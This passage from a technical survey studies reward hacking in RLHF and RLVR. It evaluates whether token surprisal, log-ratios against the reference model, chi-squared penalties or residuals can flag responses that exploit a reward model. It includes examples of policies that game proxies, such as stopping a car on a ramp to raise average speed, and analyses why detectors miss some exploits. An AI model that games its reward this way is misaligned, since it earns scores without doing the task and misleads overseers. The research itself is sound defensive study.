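| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 1.6 |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its own test set, but its accuracy was 9 to 18 percentage points lower on unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The share of the policy's responses that were unsupported also grew during training.

This is good evidence that reward models become less reliable on improbable text, but improbability may not explain the whole drop. PPO's responses grew towards the length limit during training, and a longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported token. Responses in the unsupported group are therefore probably longer and from later in training, and either property could make the proxy less accurate. The policy also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare tokens more common, so it probably produced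 some of the unsupported tokens by chance and not because it had learned to.

An unsupported response is not necessarily an exploit. The proxy ranked 58% of the unsupported responses in the first run correctly, and its mistakes include responses that it underrated. If an exploit is any response that the proxy prefers to the starting model's when the gold model does not, then at most 42% of those unsupported responses were exploits. The proxy also misjudged 24% of the supported responses, and a flag on unsupported tokens would have missed any exploits among them.

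The test is also limited because it used the distribution of the reward model's training data, whereas the flag uses the SFT model's. These distributions were probably similar for InstructGPT, but they can differ considerably when the preference data come from a public dataset. The flag would then mark responses that are common in the reward data but rare for the SFT model, even though the reward model can score them accurately. It would also miss responses that the SFT model often generates but the reward data lack. A developer who still has the reward data could avoid this mismatch by training a next-token output on them, as in ScoreLM.

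### Training that avoids unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues also used the same distinction to change the training. PPO normally trains the policy alongside a value model, which predicts the eventual reward of a partly written response. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), sets the value model's target to a very low number ($-15$ in the main runs) whenever the latest token is unsupported, and leaves the target unchanged otherwise. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens without any change to the rewards of responses that contain none. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

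With BSPO, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies. The five alternatives were PPO with and without a KL penalty, two methods that combine four reward models, and one that caps the proxy reward. Most of them over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the conventional methods began to over-optimise, but stayed low under BSPO.

This supports the causal argument better than the accuracy figures do, because Dai and colleagues intervened on the improbable tokens and the gold reward stopped falling. They repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. Between steps 79 and 158, the win rate against the starting model fell from 50.8% to 46.8% for ordinary PPO and rose from 57.5% to 61.5% for BSPO.

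Their comparison with the KL penalty gives less support to a flag based on the log-ratio. Whatever the strength of the penalty, gold reward under BSPO kept rising at KL divergences beyond those where the penalised runs had started to fail. A policy can evidently move far from its starting model without hacking the reward if it avoids tokens that are very unusual in the reward data. For example, it could use many mildly unusual tokens, which add up to a large log-ratio even though none of them falls below the threshold.

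BSPO worked well with thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 (between 9 and 14 nats), but gold reward improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold wrongly excludes some familiar tokens and the lowest lets some unfamiliar ones through. The range of 9 to 14 nats is a reasonable starting point for flagging single tokens, although they chose it for training, not detection.

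### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical version of the argument, based on the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one example, a traffic simulator has a few computer-controlled cars among human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. A policy trained on the proxy learned to stop a car permanently on the on-ramp, which keeps the motorway fast but leaves everyone behind the car stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, so designers could not have predicted it from the correlation in normal driving.

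They therefore define a good proxy as one whose correlation with the gold reward, written $\rho$ here, is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. A learned reward satisfies this definition if it is accurate on the reference model's responses. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gold reward's variance, $\rho$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower gold reward than the base policy. This is stricter than the definition in the first section, because it excludes a policy whose gold reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the reference model's.

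Their main theorem limits the damage. Let $G(\pi)$ and $P(\pi)$ be the policy's average gold and proxy rewards, and let $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_P$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference model's responses. Then

$$\frac{G(\pi)-G(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_G}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{P(\pi)-P(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-1$$

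is the chi-squared divergence, averaged over prompts. The theorem requires the reference model to give some probability to everything the policy writes. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the square-root term, the gold reward must have risen too.

For the proof, we standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference model's responses, and define the error as the proxy reward minus $\rho$ times the gold reward. Over those responses, the error has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. Moving from the reference model to the policy multiplies each response's probability by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can shift the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times the ratio's standard deviation, both taken under the reference model. The variance of the ratio is $\chi^2$.

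KL divergence can't replace $\chi^2$ in this bound. A correlation limits only the average squared error over the reference model's responses, and a response of probability $q$ contributes $q$ times its squared error to that average. The reward model could therefore overrate a response with $q=e^{-50}$ by tens of billions of standard deviations and still have a correlation of 0.8 with the gold reward. To prevent the policy from exploiting such an error, the penalty must grow as fast as the possible error. If $d$ is the log-ratio of a response, KL divergence is the average of $d$, while $\chi^2$ is the average of $e^d-1$. A response with a log-ratio of 20 nats counts twice as much as one with 10 nats towards KL divergence, and about 22,000 times as much towards $\chi^2$.

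The guarantee covers only small departures from the reference model. With $\rho=0.8$ and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, it rules out a fall in gold reward only if $\chi^2$ is at most 11. The KL divergence can't exceed $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so a policy that meets this condition is within 2.5 nats of the reference model. Even a proxy gain of ten standard deviations raises the limit only to 5.6 nats, and RLHF policies often move much further from the reference model than that.

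The theorem is also one-sided, because a large $\chi^2$ removes the guarantee without implying that anything has gone wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if a policy can improve on the base policy only through behaviour the base policy never shows, the bound can't guarantee the improvement. The bound doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar good answer from an unfamiliar exploit.

### Testing χ² against KL

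Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in an RLHF experiment. The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with only 70 million parameters, and the gold reward came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3. They tried nine weights for each penalty, with five random seeds per weight, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting policies' answers with the reference model's. The table gives results at the best weight for each penalty.

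| Model | Median gold reward | Standard deviation across seeds | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | – | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 | – | – |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9%–53.8% |
| $\chi^2$ penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0%–54.0% |

The two medians are close, and the main advantage of $\chi^2$ is consistency. One of the five KL runs hacked the reward badly enough to win only 11.9% of comparisons, while all five $\chi^2$ runs beat the reference model. The $\chi^2$ penalty was also easier to tune. Its median gold reward was above the reference model's at five of the nine weights, covering a hundredfold range, compared with two neighbouring weights for KL. The wider range helps a developer who has no gold reward and so can't simply pick the best weight afterwards.

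However, the KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage because Laidlaw and colleagues implemented it by adding $k_3$ to the loss. Shah and colleagues later found that this produces weaker models than subtracting $k_1$ from the reward. The experiment also tested a penalty during training, not a flag on finished responses. It suggests that very large log-ratios deserve more weight than KL divergence gives them, but it doesn't show how many of the responses with such log-ratios were exploits.

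### Heavy-tailed errors and rare exploits

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can work at all depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare. If the error is light-tailed, meaning roughly that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, the optimal policies reach arbitrarily high gold reward as the KL penalty weakens. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more gold reward than the reference model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

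As an extreme example, suppose the proxy overrates a response from the reference model by more than $t$ points with probability $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed. Errors of more than a million points then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A policy that writes such a response once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average proxy reward by 100 points at a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain at the same frequency would require about 100 nats. In this light-tailed case, the KL divergence grows in proportion to the gain, so a large enough $\beta$ makes the penalty outweigh the gain. In the heavy-tailed case, no $\beta$ is large enough, because the policy can always produce a larger error with little extra KL divergence.

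Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications. But light tails don't make current reward models safe to optimise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked and then fell, whatever the tails of their proxies were.

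Even in the heavy-tailed example, each exploit has a log-ratio of 32 nats. The KL divergence hides the exploits because they are rare, as in the first section's example of an exploit that works on one prompt in a hundred. A fuller version of that example, which doesn't depend on heavy tails, shows how clearly the log-ratio can pick them out. Suppose an exploit has a probability of $e^{-50}$ under the reference model, and the policy uses it in 1% of its responses but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is

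$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-50}}+0.99\,\log 0.99\;\approx\;0.454-0.010\;=\;0.444 \text{ nats}.$$

Each exploit has a log-ratio of $50+\log 0.01$, or about 45.4 nats, while every other response has a log-ratio of $-0.01$. A sample of 1,000 responses will contain about ten exploits, and sorting by log-ratio puts them all at the top. Someone reading responses at random would need to read about 100 to find the first exploit.

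This is the best argument for scoring responses one at a time, which is still necessary if a $\chi^2$ average replaces the KL average. The true $\chi^2$ in this example is about $5\times10^{17}$, nearly all of it from the exploits. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, and the estimated $\chi^2$ would then be close to zero.

In practice, training also changes the policy's ordinary responses, which makes the exploits harder to isolate. Suppose the log-ratios of the ordinary responses are normally distributed with a mean of 20 nats. If both models can produce the same responses, the average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ over the policy's output must be 1, so the variance must be twice the mean, which gives a standard deviation of 6.3 nats. Only about 4 in 100,000 ordinary responses would then exceed 45 nats, and the ten exploits would still stand out. With a mean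 of 30 nats, the standard deviation is 7.7 nats, and a threshold of 45 nats would flag about 26 of every 1,000 ordinary responses along with the ten exploits. We couldn't tell them apart by log-ratio alone.

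## Why the log-ratio rises with reward, earned or not

In the last example, exploits and ordinary responses overlapped because training had raised the log-ratios of both. The KL-penalised objective produces this overlap. In its exact solution, a response's log-ratio rises with its proxy reward, which includes the reward model's errors.

### The best policy for a penalised reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the policy that maximises the objective, a result they credit to earlier work. For each prompt it is

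$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to 1.

The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives

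$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists the conditions for this result: the policies and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses, $Z(x)$ is finite, and the reward doesn't change during the optimisation.

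Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio of each response at the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, sorting those responses by log-ratio puts them in the same order as sorting them by proxy reward. A developer who already has the rewards learns nothing more from the log-ratios. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error, and both are divided by the same $\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$, one point of either adds 5 nats to the log-ratio.

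### Two responses with the same score

Suppose $\beta=0.2$ and a user asks how to fix a leaking tap. The reward model gives 3 points to a careful answer that deserves them. It gives the same score to a confident, padded answer that leaves out the step of turning off the water and deserves 0. Every other answer the reference model might write gets 1 point, and $\log Z$ is 8.14.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Optimal policy's probability | Surprisal (nats) | Log-ratio (nats) |
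|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.001 | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 6.91 | 6.86 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 3 | 0 | 0.00096 | 13.82 | 6.86 |
| All others | 0.998999 | 1 | 1 | 0.043 | – | −3.14 |

The policy writes the careful answer 1,000 times as often as the exploit only because the reference model did too. Training multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, so the log-ratios are identical. If the reward model overrated the exploit by a further 0.4 points, the exploit's log-ratio would be 2 nats higher than the careful answer's. *GARDO* (2025) derives the same relation between pairs of samples for diffusion models, which mostly generate images, and describes reward hacking as occurring in the pairs that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

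Surprisal separates the two answers in the table only because of the reference probabilities chosen for the example. If we swapped them, the careful answer would have the higher surprisal and the log-ratios would still be equal. The reward doesn't constrain surprisal, because the formula for $\pi^*$ works with any reference model. So within one prompt, and at the optimum, any information the flag adds beyond the reward has to come from surprisal. The flag therefore depends on exploits being rarer under the reference model than good answers with the same reward.

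### Comparing different prompts

Responses to different prompts can have the same reward but different log-ratios, because $Z(x)$ varies between prompts. Suppose a second prompt is an easy question, and all the reference model's answers get 3 points. Then $\log Z=15$ and every answer has a log-ratio of zero, whereas a response with the same reward in the tap example had a log-ratio of 6.86 nats.

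The log-ratio measures how far a reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average of the reference model's rewards, weighted towards the highest. For the tap prompt this average is 1.63 points. The comparison is useful if a reward model generally scores some kinds of prompt higher, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy or the log-ratios. But a reward far above what the reference model usually gets could mean that the response is much better or that the reward is badly wrong.

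Computing this baseline separately requires estimating $Z(x)$, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and rare, high-scoring responses can dominate it. In the tap example, 100 samples would include neither high-scoring answer about 90% of the time, and the estimate of $\log Z$ would then be 5 instead of 8.14.

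### Where the identity stops

The identity describes an ideal policy, and real training departs from it in several ways. The simplest is to drop the penalty, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their runs. This sets $\beta$ to zero, and the identity is then undefined because it divides by $\beta$. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without regularisation, any distribution over the correct responses to a problem is optimal, so two correct responses with the same reward can have very different log-ratios.

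A small $\beta$ can have a similar effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. The ideal result is the reference model restricted to valid outputs. If the reference model's outputs are valid half the time, each valid one would have a log-ratio of 0.69 nats. The paper predicts that when the network can't represent this ideal, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards a policy that gives nearly the same output every time. If the reference model gave that output once in 10,000 attempts, its log-ratio would be about 9.2 nats, even though it earns no more reward than any other valid output.

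GRPO has a different optimum, because it uses $k_3$ as a separate loss term. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for policies that have stopped changing, the gradient of this term matches that of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Ignoring GRPO's limits on large updates, they find that with large groups of responses

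$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{1}{1-u},\qquad u=\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\beta\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses to the prompt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a ratio of the same shape for this reversed divergence. The log-ratio still rises with the reward, so the ranking within a prompt survives, but the straight line doesn't. Values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 for $u$ give log-ratios of 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6 nats.

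With groups of two responses, GRPO uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. Vojnovic and Yun show that if a prompt has two possible answers with fixed rewards, the better-scoring one ends up with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. At $\beta=0.04$, the software default they mention, that is 96%, no matter how small its lead in reward or how rare it was under the reference model. Its log-ratio is then within about 0.04 nats of its surprisal under that model, and is almost no guide to how much reward the answer earned.

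Some methods also change the reference model during training. ProRL, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), periodically replaces it with a recent copy of the policy to keep the penalty from dominating training. An exploit that the policy had fully learned before a replacement would have a log-ratio near zero against the new reference model. The flag should therefore use the original SFT model, even if the training log doesn't.

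*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the log-ratio no longer recovers the exact reward when an agent uses tools and the environment responds unpredictably. For example, a search might happen to return the right page, which raises the reward even though the log-ratio includes only the policy's own choices.

### What the residual could show

If the log-ratio mostly repeats the reward, it makes sense to subtract the part that the reward explains. What remains is the residual:

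$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x).$$

At the optimum, the residual is zero for every response. For two responses to the same prompt, $\log Z(x)$ cancels, so we can compare their residuals without estimating it. If both responses have a reward of 3 but their log-ratios are 7 and 12 nats, the reward explains none of the 5-nat difference.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a general version of the identity that shows where such differences come from. Any policy implicitly assigns a value to each token it might write next. The Bellman error at a token is the gap between that value and the value implied by the reward and the next step. Apart from a constant for the prompt, the residual is the sum of these errors over the response, divided by $\beta$. A high residual means the policy favours the response more than its reward justifies.

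A response's log-ratio can be higher than its reward predicts for innocent reasons, such as unfinished training or a collapse onto one phrasing. The policy may also have picked up a habit on other prompts, where it earned more reward. An exploit that works as a template might spread this way, but so might the habit of checking arithmetic. If the policy has learned an exploit exactly in proportion to its reward, the residual (the gap between the actual and predicted log-ratio) is zero. The residual could therefore at best identify some exploits, and only together with other evidence.

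No published work seems to have tested the residual as a detector of reward hacking. Recent detectors use other signals. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning a model needs. Both target models whose written reasoning looks plausible but conceals a shortcut.

### A trade-off between probability and reward

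Surprisal is the part of the flag that the reward doesn't determine, so it matters how surprisal and reward are related in a policy's output. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied this relationship in theory and by experiment in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They call the reference model the prior and a collection of sampled responses a corpus.

Their main proposition concerns a corpus of $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ sampled from the optimal policy. For any margin $\varepsilon>0$, if $N$ is large enough, then with high probability

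$$\left|\,C+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)+\frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^N r(y_i)\,\right|<\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the policy's entropy minus $\log Z$. The two averages must add up to nearly the same number in every typical corpus, so one can rise only if the other falls. At $\beta=0.2$, a corpus with an average reward one point higher has an average log-probability about 5 nats lower.

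The argument uses the typical set, illustrated earlier with coin tosses. A policy's entropy is the expected surprisal of its responses under the policy itself. If $V$ is the variance of that surprisal, then by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that the average over $N$ samples differs from the entropy by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $V/(N\varepsilon^2)$. By the identity, the policy's log-probability of each response equals $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta-\log Z$, and substituting this gives the proposition.

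The limit depends on corpus size. If the surprisal has a standard deviation of 20 nats, then $V=400$, and for $\varepsilon=1$ and $N=200{,}000$ the chance of a miss is at most 0.2%. For a single response, the same formula gives a limit of 400, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Tan and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for transformers, the usual design of language models. That limit shrinks exponentially with $N$, but it still applies to averages.

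The proposition also doesn't guarantee that the trade-off will be visible. When many large corpora are sampled from the same policy with the same settings, each average is nearly the same across corpora, so all the corpora land near one point. To spread them along the line, Tan and colleagues change the sampling settings, such as the temperature. The altered samples no longer come from the optimal policy, so the proposition doesn't strictly cover them. Tan and colleagues argue that it carries over for some settings, but under simplifying assumptions that exclude temperature.

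### The Llama 2 experiment

Tan and colleagues took three existing models based on Llama 2 7B: a prior, a reward model and a policy trained with RLHF from the first two. They drew 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset and generated two responses to each prompt under each of 25 settings, which combined several ways of excluding improbable tokens with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. This produced 50,000 responses, each with a reward and a log-probability under the prior.

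To avoid generating more text, they resampled the 2,000 responses from each setting into 2,000 corpora of 200,000 draws each, then computed the average reward and average log-probability of every corpus. Across all 50,000 corpora, the correlation between the two averages was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave lower average log-probability and higher average reward.

Across the 50,000 single responses, the rank correlation was +0.38. More probable responses tended to get higher rewards.

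This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between individuals changes direction between group averages. Two invented settings with two responses each are enough to produce it:

| Setting | Less probable response | More probable response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | log-probability −200, reward 0.0 | log-probability −100, reward 2.0 | log-probability −150, reward 1.0 |
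| High temperature | log-probability −210, reward 0.2 | log-probability −110, reward 2.2 | log-probability −160, reward 1.2 |

At each temperature, the more probable of the two responses has a much higher reward. Raising the temperature makes both responses slightly less probable and slightly better rewarded. Averaging the two responses at each temperature removes the large difference between them and leaves only the small shift between temperatures, in which reward rises as probability falls.

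Tan and colleagues expect the positive correlation wherever the reward reflects the general quality of text, because a model trained on human writing should assign higher probability to good text. They suggest that Llama 2's training data probably included text like the helpful answers. Length may also contribute, since they use the total log-probability of a response. They saw the same reversal in a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial strings, where the correlation was −0.92 for typical corpora but the rank correlation was +0.43 for single strings.

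The correlation of −0.93 mostly compares 25 settings, not 50,000 independent corpora, because the corpora from each setting form a tight cluster. If single log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 100 nats, an average over 200,000 draws varies by only about 0.2 nats. Tan and colleagues also treat $Z$ as one constant, although it differs between prompts. They measure quality with the same reward model used to train the policy, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reward at high temperatures was earned.

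The −0.93 means that average surprisal can be expected to rise when a change in sampling settings raises average reward, but not that an improbable response is likely to have a high reward. The +0.38, which is more directly relevant to single responses, means that the most surprising responses in this experiment tended to have low rewards. A flag based on surprisal alone would mark many of these low-reward responses, which aren't exploits because an exploit has a high proxy reward by definition.

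This suggests applying the flag only to responses with high rewards. If reward and log-probability followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.38, about 2 responses in 1,000 would be in the top tenth for both reward and surprisal, compared with 10 in 1,000 if the two were unrelated. The list of responses to read would therefore be short, but the experiment doesn't show how many of them would be exploits.

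### When the log-ratio is the reward

Rafailov and colleagues used the identity above to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that need no separate reward model. As in reward-model training, the difference between two responses' rewards gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. For two responses to the same prompt, $\log Z(x)$ cancels from this difference, which leaves

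$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell_1-\ell_2)}},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-ratios of the two responses. DPO adjusts the policy to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For example, with $\beta=0.2$ and log-ratios of 4 and −1 nats, the first response has a 73% chance of being the preferred one.

The quantity $\beta\ell$, called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. For a given prompt, flagging the responses with the highest log-ratios therefore flags those with the highest proxy rewards. The residual can't be used to detect reward hacking either, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the residual is always zero. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out for a related method, this implicit reward changes with the policy, so the identity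 doesn't mean that training has maximised any fixed score.

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with a DPO model based on Mistral 7B and found a correlation of −0.97 across corpora. But they computed the reward from the ratio of the policy's probability to the prior's. A lower probability under the prior raises this reward, so part of the negative correlation comes from how the reward is defined.

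The implicit reward is also a poor guide to quality. For DPO and a similar method called SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found little or no relationship between how accurately the implicit reward picked out the preferred summary and how often the policy's own summaries won comparisons. Response length alone explained part of the variation in log-ratios, especially in the smallest models and under tight limits on KL divergence.

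They trace part of the problem to the data. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many different policies fit them equally well, and some of those policies favour responses unlike any in the data. To show this, they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair. A response can therefore have a high log-ratio in a DPO model even if no labeler or reward model favoured anything like it. The log-ratio alone doesn't distinguish such a response from one that the preference data support.

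## How improbable better answers are in practice

A good answer can have the same log-ratio as an exploit, but this objection to the flag matters only if good answers are often improbable under the reference model. Most of the relevant measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. This keeps the proxy reward close to the gold reward, so a higher score usually means a better answer. RLVR often starts from a pretrained base model with no supervised fine-tuning, and in those experiments the base model takes the place of the reference model.

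### Answers that were already likely

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test that most resembles the low-likelihood flag. They picked two problems at random from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and had Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with RLVR each write 16 answers to each problem. They then computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the base model's own range, which means the base model gave them a higher likelihood per token than many of its own answers.

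A one-sided threshold on mean surprisal would flag few of these answers. A two-sided threshold might do worse, because it could flag the better answers for being too probable.

A mean over tokens can hide one unlikely step, and two problems make a very small sample. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same trend from 16 answers to every problem in several test sets. As training went on, the policy's answers had lower and lower perplexity under the base model. Accuracy improved on problems the base model was already likely to solve and got worse on those it rarely solved.

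The log-ratio can also stay small. When the reward depends only on whether an output is valid, training ideally removes the wrong answers and changes nothing else. Every correct answer then has a log-ratio of $-\log s$, where $s$ is the base model's success rate on the problem. That is 2.3 nats for a problem the base model solves one time in ten, and 5.5 nats for one it solves once in 256 attempts.

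Large gains in accuracy can require only a small departure from the reference model. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a trained model solved 96% of hard graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt, while its base model solved 12%. If every puzzle had those two success rates, correct answers would need a log-ratio of only 2.1 nats. Real policies move further than this because training also changes wording and length, but correct answers do not require those changes.

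### The dispute over new solutions

This account assumes that the base model could already produce the better answers, which researchers dispute. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Yue and colleagues found that 450 steps of GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on held-out competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts, while a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones, an effect often called sharpening.

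Wu and colleagues looked for exceptions with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem. They tested the second version of the model trained with ProRL, the long training recipe that periodically replaces its reference model. It solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but lost 175 that the base model could solve. Losses exceeded gains for all eight models they compared. Still, on three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL version kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts they tried. NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, however, reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that prolonged training did expand what the model could solve, although progress stalled after thousands of steps.

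*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@k totals are the wrong evidence, because overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned anything new. It therefore tracks only problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, and some of these became solvable during training. Restricting the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

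Wen, Liu and Zheng (2025) object instead that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, some of the base model's successes at large $k$ may not be real solutions. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the hardest problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and five of six on AIME24 had at least one sound solution. These samples are small, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of the base model's coverage.

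Papers from 2026 haven't settled the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found that first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They interpret this as sharpening, but pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. So few problems were unsolved at the start that the test provides little evidence about new abilities either way.

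*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve lets it build longer chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. Theoretical work cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning often can't succeed unless the base model gives the desired answers reasonable probability. The two claims are compatible because each step can be likely under the base model even if the whole chain is rare.

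Suppose a solution takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of one in 100,000, which is a surprisal of 11.5 nats. If training raises each step to 90%, the policy completes the solution 59% of the time, and the log-ratio is 11 nats, or 2.2 nats per step. A threshold on the maximum token value would not flag the solution, but a threshold on the sum might, even though nothing is wrong with the answer.

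The dispute also matters less for the flag than it seems to. If a base model fails 256 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1.2%, so the surprisal of a success is above 4.4 nats. After 8,192 failures, the lower limit is 7.9 nats. The true value could be 50 nats in either case. But a solution that counts as new in this literature may be only 5 or 10 nats out of the ordinary, which is easy to miss in a response whose wording alone has a surprisal of several hundred nats.

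### Answers from stronger models

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) more clearly adds something new. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. We should expect the stronger model's answers to be less likely under the weaker one, and the measurements mostly support this.

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write long solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and scored the solutions under smaller base models. For six of the eleven, the table gives the mean surprisal of their solutions under Qwen2.5-7B and their own accuracy on four sets of test problems.

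| Source of the solutions | Accuracy of the source | Mean surprisal per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 0.55 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3% | 0.60 |
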